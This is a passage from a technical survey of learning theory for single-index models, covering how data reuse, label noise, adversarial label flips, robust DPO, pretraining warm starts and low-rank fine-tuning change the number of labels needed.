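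The algorithm of Lee and colleagues still differs considerably from ordinary training. It draws a fresh batch after every two steps, trains the two layers separately, uses randomly chosen polynomial activations, and pulls the weights partway back after each pair of steps to control the noise. In a more realistic simulation, they trained a network of 1,024 standard ReLU neurons on z³ − 3z in two ways. Gradient descent for 16,384 steps on one fixed dataset reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD did not achieve even weak recovery with d² examples or more.

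Some practical optimizers take several gradient steps on the same data. Arnaboldi and colleagues give lookahead optimizers, extragradient methods and sharpness-aware minimization as examples. Arnaboldi and colleagues also identify targets that remain hard even when data are reused. These include sparse parities, such as the product of six coordinates that are each +1 or −1. Parity labels take only two values, so the terms in y² and y³ add no information beyond y.

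### The learning rate decides which exponent applies

Repetition gives the faster rate only if the learning rate of the first step is large enough. In the expansion above, the y² term carries a factor ηd and the y³ term a factor (ηd)². If the learning rate is too small, these terms have little effect and the learner behaves like one-pass SGD.

*From Information to Generative Exponent* works out where the change happens. For z³ − 3z, the number of labels is about d² when η is at or below d^(−3/2). Above that it falls as 1/(η²d), until it reaches about d at η = 1/d, the largest rate the theorem allows. With d = 1,000 and logarithms dropped:

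| Learning rate of the first step | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00003 or less | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |

A learning rate about 30 times too small therefore requires 1,000 times as many labels. This may explain why the best guarantees for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps still depend on the information exponent, even though this method continuously reuses the whole dataset.

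The same paper introduces a variant called alternating SGD, which reuses the example without repeating a step on the same weights. It updates the network's output weight first, then uses the new value to update w. The second update contains y², so for z³ − 3z the number of labels can fall from about d² to about d. The transition occurs at a learning rate of d^(−1/2) for the output weight. Deeper networks can produce higher powers of y, but the proof covers only sparse networks under conditions that are hard to check.

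Simulations with a single neuron and d = 25, 50 and 75 showed the predicted pattern for both algorithms. The number of labels needed stayed flat at low learning rates and then fell as a power of the rate, and the turning point moved to lower rates as d grew. Because these dimensions are small, the simulations test the shape of the transition better than its exact location.

### Training on the whole dataset at every step

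For even link functions, transforming the labels cannot lower the exponent below 2, so two-step reuse still needs about d log d labels. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* proves that many passes can remove the logarithm in at least one setting. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and the link function is z² cut off at a constant M. The learner keeps w at length 1 and follows the gradient of the correlation loss over the full dataset in infinitesimal steps. A number of labels proportional to d is enough for it to reach a fixed overlap with the hidden direction, while one-pass SGD with the same link function needs about d log d.

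The paper proves that without the cutoff, using plain z², full-batch training on this loss finds nothing when n is much smaller than d log d. Training then amounts to finding the leading direction of the matrix (2/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. The largest square among n standard normal variables is about 2·log n, so a few examples with extreme labels can dominate the matrix and pull w towards their own inputs. The cutoff limits how much any one example can contribute.

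The gain is a factor of log d, or about 7 at d = 1,000. The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times M⁴d, and M was 8 in the simulations, which makes M⁴ 4,096. The proof therefore establishes an advantage only for extremely large d. The simulations are more encouraging, because with the cutoff the overlap at a fixed ratio n/d barely changed as d grew, while without it the required ratio rose in proportion to log d.

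The paper also proves that, for ordinary squared error and a tiny starting w, full-batch descent reaches v exactly in the limit, with n proportional to d. The search takes about log d steps. In simulations with ten examples per dimension, the number of steps also grew logarithmically with d.

### Larger batches

Averaging the gradient over a batch of fresh examples reduces the number of steps but not the number of labels. A batch of size B divides the squared noise by B, which allows a learning rate B times larger. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, proved that for k of 3 or more, larger batches reduce the number of steps in this way up to B ≈ d^(k/2). For k = 3 and d = 1,000, batches of about 32,000 examples reduce a million steps to about 32, but training still uses about a million labels.

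With squared error, increasing the batch beyond that size no longer reduces the number of steps, because the part of the gradient that comes from the network's own predictions dominates and pushes the overlap back towards zero. The correlation loss lacks this term, so larger batches keep reducing the number of steps up to a batch size of d^(k−1), where the number of steps is a power of log d.

### Changing the inputs

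The plateau also depends on the inputs being centred exactly on zero. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, studied inputs that are all shifted by the same random vector α, whose coordinates are standard normal. The label then depends on f(z + μ), where μ = v·α. For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the first Hermite coefficient of the shifted function is 3μ², which is zero only if μ is zero, so any other shift μ turns the k = 3 problem into a k = 1 problem.

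Cornacchia and colleagues proved that this happens for a broad class of link functions. Their learner trains on shifted inputs until it has a useful overlap, then switches to centred ones. If it knows the link function, it needs about d(log d)² labels and succeeds in almost half of runs, because the other half start with a negative overlap. If it has to learn the link function too, the proven number of labels rises to about d² log d. Similarly, when labels depend on a few coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1, a two-layer network can learn any such rule from about d² shifted examples, including the six-way product that would otherwise need about d⁵.

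The shift moves each coordinate by about one standard deviation, although the paper calls it small. Real inputs are rarely centred at zero, so the worst plateaus in the Gaussian theory may be rare in practice. The theorem does not quite prove this, because its learner needs both shifted and centred data.

A learner can also choose which inputs to have labelled. In *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026), each query is a mixture of the current estimate w and a random direction perpendicular to it. As w improves, the queries have a larger component along v and fall where the link function is steeper, so each label becomes more informative.

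For f(z) = zᵖ with odd p ≥ 3, the search takes about dᵖ labels, while every method that fixes its inputs in advance needs at least d^(p+1), so choosing the queries saves a factor of d. These figures are not comparable with the Gaussian ones, because the inputs here have length 1 instead of about √d, which makes the signal much weaker. The link function must also be increasing, or be an even function that increases for positive z. Rajaraman and Han simulated z³ at d = 20, averaging 100 runs, and the learner found the target reliably, though the overlap sometimes fell along the way.

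### The methods compared

The third column applies each rate to z³ − 3z at d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Labels needed | Example | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-pass SGD, k ≥ 3 | d^(k−1) | 10⁶ | Known link function |
| One pass with larger batches, k ≥ 3 | d^(k−1), in fewer steps | 10⁶ | Batches up to d^(k/2) on squared error |
| Smoothed loss, k ≥ 3 | d^(k/2) | 3 × 10⁴ | Known link function |
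| Each example twice | d for polynomials; d^(k*−1) if k* ≥ 3 | 10³ | Large first step; layers trained separately |
| Transformed labels with perturbed weights | d^(k*/2), or d if larger | 10³ | Known k* |
| Full-batch descent | d, against d log d for one pass | – | Noiseless labels; z² with a cutoff |
| Randomly shifted inputs | d | 10³ | Known link function; shifted and centred data |
| Chosen inputs, link zᵖ with odd p ≥ 3 | dᵖ, against at least d^(p+1) | – | Inputs of length 1; known link function |

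Supervised fine-tuning usually runs for several epochs with minibatches and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. The row for using each example twice is the closest match, but its theorem assumes the two steps on an example are consecutive, whereas training in epochs puts a full pass through the data between them. None of these theorems covers Adam. Reward models are usually trained for a single pass, so the row for larger batches applies to them. Transforming their labels also gains nothing because the labels are yes-or-no, and if the reward is linear, these methods could improve little except the constant.

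## What is proved about random label errors

Random label errors slow gradient descent without changing the direction it finds. For one-pass SGD and preference learning, they multiply the number of labels needed by a factor that depends on the flip rate p but not on the dimension d.

### What flips cost one-pass SGD

Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and the learner minimises the correlation loss. Each example then moves w by η·y·g′(w·x)·x, where g is the neuron's activation function. Flipping a label reverses this step. A fraction p of the steps reverse, so the average step is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the clean one. Each step keeps its length because y² is 1 either way, so flips weaken the signal without changing the noise.

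The rough calculation that gave d^(k−1) for clean labels also works for labels with random errors. The gain in overlap per step falls from η·C·m^(k−1) to (1 − 2p)·η·C·m^(k−1), while rescaling w still removes about η²·d·m/2. The largest useful step size is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2p. The gain per unit of step size is multiplied by the same factor, so each example produces only (1 − 2p)² as much progress, and SGD needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels.

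| Flip rate p | Remaining signal, 1 − 2p | Labels needed, relative to clean ones | Equivalent of 10,000 clean labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 16,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Lowering the error rate from 10% to zero reduces the number of labels needed by about a third, while lowering it from 45% to 40% reduces the number by three quarters. The factor also assumes that the learner lowers its learning rate. At p = 0.45, the largest learning rate that works for clean labels is ten times too high. If k is 2 or more, a learner that kept that rate would stay on the plateau no matter how many labels it received.

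If unlabelled examples are plentiful, labelling new ones is better than collecting several labels for each. The majority of three independent raters who each err 30% of the time is wrong 21.6% of the time. This lowers the factor for examples from 6.25 to 3.1, but each example now needs three labels, so the factor for total labels rises to 9.3.

Additive noise works through the other side of the balance. If the label is f(v·x) + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and variance σ², the average step does not change, but the squared length of a typical step grows with the average squared label. The number of labels grows by a factor of

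1 + σ²/(average of f²).

For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of f² is 6, so noise of variance 6 doubles the number of examples needed. The same formula applies when each ±1 label is flipped with probability p. The observed label then equals 1 − 2p times the clean label plus an error of mean zero, and dividing by 1 − 2p gives the clean label plus noise of variance 1/(1 − 2p)² − 1.

Cubing the label also still works under additive noise. For z³ − 3z, the noise adds 3σ²(z³ − 3z) and a constant to the average cubed label. Neither term has a first-order Hermite component, so the first Hermite coefficient stays at 324, although the steps become noisier.

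Only part of this is proved for SGD. The bounds of Ben Arous and colleagues allow independent additive noise, which therefore doesn't change the power of d. They also cover labels flipped at any fixed rate p below one half, because flips only multiply the slope of the average correlation loss by 1 − 2p. The exact factors by which noise increases the number of examples remain heuristic, because the bounds leave out constants. The power of d can change if p approaches one half as d grows. For example, if 1 − 2p = d^(−1/4), the factor is √d.

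### The same factor in preference learning

For linear rewards, theorists have proved the factor itself, up to a constant. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats

β·log(π(a)/π₀(a))

as the reward of answer a. Here π(a) is the answer's probability under the current model, π₀(a) is its probability before preference training, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss on a pair is −log σ(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected one). If the log-probabilities are linear in d known features, apart from a normalising term, this is the same kind of logistic regression as reward modelling with a linear reward, so k is again 1.

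Random label flips pull the observed odds towards even, so ordinary DPO learns preferences that are too weak. With Gaussian features, this shortens the learned vector without changing its direction, but that isn't guaranteed with real features.

Chowdhury and colleagues correct the bias with a method called robust DPO, or rDPO. Let L be the loss on the pair as recorded and L′ the loss with the two answers swapped. Robust DPO minimises

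[(1 − p)·L − p·L′]/(1 − 2p).

To see why this works, average over the flips. The clean loss appears with weight [(1 − p)² − p²]/(1 − 2p), which is 1, and the two contributions of the swapped loss cancel. Noisy data therefore give the clean loss on average, but dividing by 1 − 2p magnifies the random variation. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in the learned parameters is at most a constant times

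(1/(1 − 2p))·√(d/n).

Keeping this error fixed takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels. The proof assumes that the learner knows p and that the preference data vary along every feature. In practice, the researchers tune p by cross-validation.

No cleverer method can avoid the cost. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, considered raters who protect their privacy by reversing their own answers with a known probability, which produces the same data as random flips. They proved that for large n, every estimator has an average squared error of at least order

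(d/n)·(1 + p²/(1 − 2p)²).

The expression in brackets is always at least a fifth of 1/(1 − 2p)², so the factor is correct up to a constant. The corrected loss works for every p below one half, but the same paper's guarantee for ordinary maximum likelihood, even with the flips built into the model, holds only if a flip is less likely than a rater honestly choosing the worse answer in the most lopsided possible pair.

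*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improves the 2024 bound on how much reward the trained model loses. When the data cover some features poorly, the 2024 bound contains a term that falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. The 2025 paper proves a rate of 1/√n for the same algorithm, which reduces the factor of 16 to 4. The constants in all these bounds grow exponentially with the range of the reward, so the bounds are of little use for working out how many labels to buy.

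Flip rates may also vary between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows for this and proves that, with unlimited data, a corrected loss recovers the parameters that clean labels would give. Its guarantee for learning the flip probabilities assumes starting from an accurate reward model or policy, which is close to assuming the problem is already solved.

Averaging also works for some judgments that involve many directions. In *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels*, Alishahi, Little and Phillips (2023) studied raters who call two items "close" or "far" according to a hidden weighted distance. They proved that a learner whose loss matches the type of noise can recover the distance to any precision from noisy answers. The number of answers needed grows roughly as d², because the unknown is a d-by-d matrix.

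### When noise destroys a shortcut

For some targets, a few random errors turn an easy problem into one that cryptographers assume is intractable. One such target is a parity function, where each input is a string of d bits and the label records whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. With exact labels, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, whose unknowns indicate which bits belong to the subset. Slightly more than d examples usually determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about d³ operations by adding equations together to cancel unknowns.

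With flipped labels, this is the problem of learning parity with noise, and elimination fails. A sum of r equations is correct only if an even number of its labels are wrong, which happens with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^r. At p = 0.1, a sum of 20 equations is correct 50.6% of the time, and at d = 1,000 elimination combines hundreds of equations. A search through all 2^d subsets would still find the right one from a number of examples proportional to d. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman needs only roughly 2^(d/log d) steps, but that is still far too many for large d.

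Lattice methods are a comparable shortcut for real-valued labels. One example is phase retrieval with exact labels y = (v·x)² and d + 1 inputs. The inputs are linearly dependent, so some known coefficients aᵢ satisfy Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0, and therefore Σ aᵢ(v·xᵢ) = 0. Each label gives the size of v·xᵢ but not its sign. Of the 2^(d+1) sign patterns, only the correct one and the one with every sign flipped make the sum exactly zero. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which searches for short vectors in regular grids of points called lattices, can find the correct pattern, up to that flip, efficiently if the labels are precise enough.

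With so many patterns, some wrong ones bring the sum within about 2^(−d) of zero, so at d = 1,000 the labels need at least 1,000 correct binary digits. Noise of one part in a thousand leaves only about ten correct. Song, Zadik and Bruna applied lattice methods to such problems in 2021. They also proved that, for rapidly oscillating periodic link functions, any efficient learner that tolerated even polynomially small label noise would yield a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problems that underlie much of modern cryptography.

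Noise harms SGD much less because SGD uses averages over examples rather than exact relations between them. Flipping each label with probability p only multiplies the relevant averages by 1 − 2p, so measuring them to the same relative accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels. Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in the 1990s to describe learners with this kind of tolerance.

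SGD has difficulty learning parities and high-frequency sine waves even from perfect labels, so its tolerance of random label errors is less impressive than it sounds. Noise stops lattice methods from working, but these methods wouldn't work on preference labels even without noise, because each label holds only one bit, which is far too little for them.

### Repeated passes and memorized errors

One-pass SGD has little chance to memorize wrong labels, but repeated passes let the network fit them. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves how this happens in a two-layer convolutional network trained with full-batch gradient descent. Each input consists of a signal, which is a fixed vector μ multiplied by the true label, and a random vector that is different for every example and unrelated to the label.

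Training goes through two stages. In the first, correct and wrong labels push the weights in opposite directions along μ, and the network learns the signal because most labels are correct. Each random vector has less influence because it gets a push from only one example. By the end of this stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including those with flipped labels.

The correctly labelled examples then have a low loss and contribute little to the gradient, while the flipped ones still contribute a lot. The network reduces the loss on the flipped examples by memorizing their random vectors. By the time the training loss approaches zero, the network has fitted a constant fraction of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the flip rate.

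This lower bound on the test error depends on an unusual test set, whose inputs reuse random vectors from the training data with fresh noise added. The setup imitates irrelevant features that recur in real data, such as the background of a photograph. Memorization would probably do less harm on inputs that shared only the signal with the training set.

The two stages also appear in the paper's experiments. In a simulation with 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy on the flipped labels fell to zero and then rose again. The same happened when an image classifier learned to tell aeroplanes from cars with 20% of the labels flipped. It eventually fitted all the wrong labels, and its test accuracy stayed below that of a classifier trained on clean labels.

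Stopping at the end of the first stage provably gives a very low test error. A developer cannot calculate in advance when that stage will end, but can track accuracy on held-out examples to decide when to stop. Noisy held-out labels also work if their errors are random. If each label is flipped with probability p < 1/2, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of p + (1 − 2p)·a, so the two accuracies peak at the same time.

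At that point, the loss is also at most log 2 on every correctly labeled example and at least log 2 on every flipped one, so it separates the two groups perfectly. A developer could discard the high-loss examples and continue training. This only works once the network has found the signal, so it doesn't shorten the initial search. The theorem also requires d to exceed roughly n² and covers only random flips. If wrong labels share a pattern, a network can learn that pattern in the first stage along with the signal.

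### When an adversary chooses the errors

The guarantees change if someone can choose which labels to corrupt. If the correct label is sign(v·x), an adversary who controls 5% of the labels can make them all match a direction 9 degrees away from v. No algorithm can then determine which of the two directions is correct, however many labels it has. Random flips at the same rate would raise the number of labels needed by only 23%.

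Zhou and colleagues found a similar floor for preference learning. If an adversary inspects the data and then sets a fraction α of the labels, and the data cover all directions well, their bound on the parameter error is a constant times

α + (1/(1 − 2p))/√n.

More labels shrink only the second term. With poorer coverage, α becomes √α, so corrupting 1% of the labels contributes 0.1 instead of 0.01. These are upper bounds, and the researchers conjecture that the dependence on α cannot be improved under good coverage.

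The bound also depends on the order of the errors. If the adversary acts after the random flips, the first term grows to α/(1 − 2p), because the corrected loss gives every label, including those the adversary corrupted, extra weight to compensate for the flips. At p = 0.4, corrupting 1% of the labels after the flips contributes as much to the bound as corrupting 5% before them.

Coordinated errors are especially damaging during the search. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the initial pull towards v is so weak that an adversary who knew w could cancel it by corrupting, by a rough estimate, one label in a thousand.

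Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models*, avoid this problem by replacing the random start. Their algorithm averages the label times the k-th order Hermite polynomials of the whole input, arranges the result as a matrix, and takes a first estimate of v from its leading singular vector. This estimate has an overlap of at least one half with v, and a form of minibatch SGD can then refine it. The method needs about d^⌈k/2⌉ + d/ε labels, where ⌈k/2⌉ means k/2 rounded up. At d = 1,000, the first term is a million for both k = 3 and k = 4. The paper also shows that the smoothing method of Damian and colleagues and their later algorithm based on label transformations fail under adversarial errors.

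The guarantee is that the learner's error is at most C·OPT + ε, where C is a constant and OPT is the smallest average squared error that any direction achieves on the corrupted data. There is strong evidence that reducing C to 1 would take an impractical amount of computation, even for the simple link function max(z, 0).

For increasing link functions, the learner does not have to know f. *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proved that about d/ε² labels are enough in this case for a broad class of input distributions. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to step functions, and therefore to yes-or-no labels, when the inputs are Gaussian. Such guarantees are less useful in practice when C is large. If the best direction mislabels 10% of examples and C is 5, the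 learner may do no better than chance.

A defender can still limit the damage without knowing which labels are wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that log-probabilities are linear in known features. Swapping the two answers in a pair then changes the pair's gradient by a fixed vector, whose length is β times the distance between the answers' features. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much harm each flip could do. If an attacker can flip at most K of N labels, the method removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most harm. The remaining bias in the gradient is at most of order K/N.

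The defence removes the pairs whose answers differ most, so it also discards some of the most informative comparisons. Its bound shrinks as the dataset grows if K is fixed, but not if the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the labels.

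## What is proved about pretraining as a starting point

Most of the label counts so far assume that w starts in a random direction, with an overlap of about 1/√d. Pretraining should give w a larger initial overlap, and the rough escape calculation shows how many fewer labels are then needed.

For k of 3 or more, that calculation puts the number of labels for a starting overlap m0 at about

d·m0^(−2(k−2)).

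With a random start, this is the familiar d^(k−1). With a warm start, where the overlap does not shrink as d grows, it is proportional to d for every k. At d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms, the formula gives:

| Starting overlap m0 | Angle from the target | Labels, k = 3 | Labels, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 (random) | 88° | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 84° | 10⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 0.3 | 73° | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
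| 0.5 | 60° | 4 × 10³ | 1.6 × 10⁴ |

An overlap of 0.1 leaves w almost perpendicular to the target, but it reduces the number of examples needed for k = 4 by a factor of 100. The reduction is much smaller for easier link functions. For k = 2, a warm start removes only the factor log d, and for k = 1 there is no plateau to shorten.

A better start also makes runs more reliable. With the largest useful steps, the random changes in the overlap add up to about 1/√d over the climb, whatever m0 is. At d = 1,000 that is about 0.03, which is as large as the overlap of a random start but only a third of a starting overlap of 0.1.

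The figures in the table are heuristic, but a theorem supports them. *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025) extends the proof of Ben Arous and colleagues to better starting directions. It shows that one-pass SGD reaches the target if the number of labels is much larger than d·m0^(−2(k−2))·(log d)². For a warm start, a number much larger than d is enough. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a known link function and a given starting direction, for example one obtained by training on a related task.

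*Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves a larger bound, showing that about d·m0^(−2(k−1)) labels are enough for gradient descent on a full dataset. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, that is 10⁹ labels at m0 = 0.1 (100 times the heuristic figure) and 64,000 at m0 = 0.5 (4 times). The extra factor of 1/m0² arises because the proof requires the gradient to be accurate in every direction at once, including directions that w never reaches. This bound and the smaller one are upper bounds for different algorithms, so they don't conflict.

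According to *From Information to Generative Exponent*, descent from a warm start needs roughly d labels, up to logarithmic factors, and those same labels are enough to fit an unknown link function as well.

### Pretraining as principal component analysis

Pretraining on unlabelled data can provide information about v only if the distribution of the inputs depends on v. Standard Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so pretraining on them provides no information about v.

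Jones-McCormick and colleagues therefore changed the inputs, raising the variance from 1 to 1 + κ along a single direction q, which has an overlap of ρ with the target direction v. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance. It represents data in which one feature varies a great deal and is also related to what the labels measure.

The model of pretraining is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. PCA needs no labels, and its estimate approaches q once the number of unlabelled inputs is much larger than d. The learner starts one-pass SGD from this estimate, so its initial overlap is about ρ. PCA is much simpler than next-word prediction, but some autoencoders (networks trained to reconstruct their own inputs) also learn to compute it.

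Jones-McCormick and colleagues compared this start with a random one. Their results cover every Hermite polynomial of order 3 or more, among other link functions:

- From the PCA start, SGD recovers v if the number of labels is much larger than d. This requires ρ to be large enough that the average loss leads downhill from q to v.
- From a random start, the overlap tends to zero if the number of labels is much smaller than d².

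At d = 1,000, pretraining therefore reduces the requirement from at least about a million labels to somewhat over a thousand, ignoring constants. The true gap may be wider, because the million-label figure is only a lower bound. Simulations with z³ − 3z at d = 1,000, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.45 agree with the theorems. They ran SGD for 1.5 million steps, which the researchers expected to be enough for a random start if the inputs had no spike.

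### When a random start never escapes

When q and v coincide, the problem can become impossible from a random start, even though the inputs then vary most in the target direction.

The reason is a part of the squared loss that usually plays no role, the average of f(w·x)². With ordinary Gaussian inputs, this average is the same for every w. With a spike along v, it grows as w turns towards v, because w·x then varies more. For z³ − 3z and κ = 0.5, working out the averages gives a loss of

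9m² − 47.25m³ + higher powers of m + a constant.

The first term dominates when m is small, so the loss rises with the overlap up to about 0.13 and then falls. Below that value, SGD pushes w away from the target.

Jones-McCormick and colleagues proved that for this class of link functions, there is a fixed overlap with v below which every start fails, however many labels the learner receives. The learner loses whatever overlap it started with. The theorem holds for a range of small step sizes that includes those in their other two results. They also simulated this case with κ = 0.5 and a starting overlap of 0.1, just below the threshold.

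Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found the same effect in 2023 for a neuron with activation max(z, 0). If k is 3 or more and the spike is moderate, the neuron's overlap never rises above the order of 1/√d, even with unlimited data.

The training rule causes the trap, and changing the rule removes it. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues divided w·x by its estimated standard deviation, much as batch normalization does. The average of f(w·x)² then no longer depends on w, and the spike helps even when training starts from a random direction. They also multiplied the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix so that the spike does not distort the steps. For k = 4, d = 1,000, q = v and κ = √d (about 32), their bound is about 3 × 10⁷ labels, compared with 10¹² from the same kind of proof without a spike.

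Their formulas also show that the raw overlap ρ can understate how good a starting point pretraining provides. If the learner starts exactly at q and uses the corrected rule, about d labels are enough once κ exceeds roughly 1/ρ². For example, when ρ = 0.1 and κ = 100, the spike accounts for half of the variation in v·x, and the starting overlap is 0.71 in coordinates where every direction has equal variance.

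*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of inputs to study whether a pretrained start also helps when a weaker model supplies the labels.

### Ruling out directions

Even a perfect warm start does not remove the factor of d that comes from noise in all the coordinates. Pretraining can reduce that factor too, if it shows that v lies in a much smaller space.

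Suppose the learner knows an s-dimensional subspace that contains v, and updates w only within it. The problem is then the original one with dimension s instead of d. A random start inside the subspace has an overlap of about 1/√s, and the gradient noise has a squared length of about s. The heuristic count becomes s·m0^(−2(k−2)) for k of 3 or more, and about s for k = 1.

The two benefits are separate, and a learner can have either without the other. With d = 1,000 and s = 30, the heuristic gives:

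| What pretraining provides | Labels, k = 1 | Labels, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| A random start inside the subspace, but all 1,000 coordinates still trained | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| A random start, with training confined to the subspace | 30 | 27,000 |
| An overlap of 0.5, with all 1,000 coordinates trained | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| An overlap of 0.5, with training confined to the subspace | 30 | 480 |

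The k = 1 column matters most for preference labels because a linear reward has k = 1. In this case, a warm start reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, while a smaller effective dimension reduces it proportionally.

If pretraining has produced the wrong subspace, confining the search to it limits the overlap with v. For example, if v has a component of length 0.6 outside the subspace, the overlap can never exceed 0.8, however many labels are used.

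Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, proved that gradient descent can find such a subspace. They trained a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network used in language models, on many single-index tasks. Each task had its own target direction and link function, but all the directions lay in the same r-dimensional subspace. They then used in-context learning, giving the network a new task through labelled examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

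The number of examples needed in the prompt is a power of r and does not depend on d. Any method that uses only the prompt needs at least about d examples. In the proof, one part of the network learns the shared subspace during pretraining, and the attention layer then fits the new function within it.

The dependence on d moves to pretraining, where the number of tasks must grow as a power of d that increases with the information exponent. This is worthwhile if many later tasks share the subspace. The proof gives the exponents only up to constant factors, and the exponent of r grows with the degree of the link function, so the theorem does not give usable counts. Oko and colleagues also trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on link functions of degree 3, with r = 8 and d = 16 or 32. The number of prompt examples it needed barely changed with d, while two standard methods without pretraining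 needed more. Those dimensions are too small to test the exponents.

*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) updates the model's weights on the new task's examples, aiming for a better power of r, set by the generative exponent.

Both papers rely on labelled pretraining tasks, but unlabelled data can be enough in simpler settings. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) analyses inputs that are mixtures of a few hidden factors plus noise. Pretraining on the inputs alone reduces a later linear task to a subspace with as many dimensions as there are factors.

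### Low-rank fine-tuning

Developers often restrict fine-tuning to a small number of parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze a pretrained weight matrix, add the product of two thin matrices to it, and train only those two. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, while a rank-one update to it has only 8,000 trainable parameters.

A learner that knows only that the update is rank-one must still search the whole d-dimensional input space, because the update can point in any direction. Knowing a small subspace that contains v would limit the search to that subspace.

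*Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (Dayi and Chen, 2024) proves that pretrained weights can make this search easy even when they contain no information about the new direction. The target is a pretrained two-layer network in which every neuron's weight vector has been moved by a fixed amount along one hidden direction v, some forwards and some backwards. The learner knows the pretrained weights and has to find v from labelled examples. The proof assumes that v is perpendicular to all the pretrained weight vectors, so the search starts from an overlap of only about 1/√d.

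One-pass SGD nevertheless finds v from a number of labels proportional to d, up to logarithms, whatever the information exponent of the activation function. Take a neuron that applies z³ − 3z, and write a for its pretrained projection and b for the shift along v. Its new output is

(a + b)³ − 3(a + b) = a³ − 3a + 3(a² − 1)b + 3ab² + b³.

The term 3(a² − 1)b is linear in b. Since the network already computes a, it can detect b at first order, as if k were 1. The staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues are easy to learn for the same reason, except that here the network has already learned the lower steps in pretraining.

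Dayi and Chen also proved a gap between fine-tuning and training from scratch. For every p above 2, they constructed a network and a rank-one change to it for which fine-tuning needs about d labels. Learners restricted to correlational queries need about d^(p/2) labels to learn the whole network, under the usual conversion from query tolerance to number of labels. For p = 4 and d = 1,000, fine-tuning needs about a thousand labels, and these learners need about a million.

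The proof fixes the amounts by which each neuron moves, which are weights that practitioners would train. The bounds also grow as the third or fourth power of the number of neurons, so only their dependence on d is informative. If v is not perpendicular to the pretrained weights, the problem can have several equally good solutions, and Dayi and Chen leave that case open.

### How more pretraining can slow fine-tuning

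In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier reached a less encouraging result. Their learner predicts

f((μv + b·w)·x).

The frozen vector μv represents what the model learned in pretraining, and μ, which is between 0 and 1, measures its strength. Fine-tuning trains the number b and the unit vector w. As in ordinary LoRA, b starts close to zero and w starts in a random direction. The model therefore starts with a good deal of information about v, but almost none of it is in the trainable part.

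The effect is clearest for the linear function f(z) = z, where fine-tuning has to supply the missing piece (1 − μ)v. Let m be the overlap between w and v. While b and m are small and the steps are short,

- b changes at the rate (1 − μ)m − b
- m changes at the rate (1 − μ)b.

Each quantity can grow only if the other is already non-zero, and both start near zero. Stronger pretraining makes this worse because a better frozen part leaves less error. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error that remains, so the trainable part receives smaller gradients.

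Solving the two equations gives a search time of (τ/2)·log d, where

τ = [1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)]/(2(1 − μ)²).

| Strength of pretraining, μ | Error before fine-tuning, relative to no pretraining | τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 101 |

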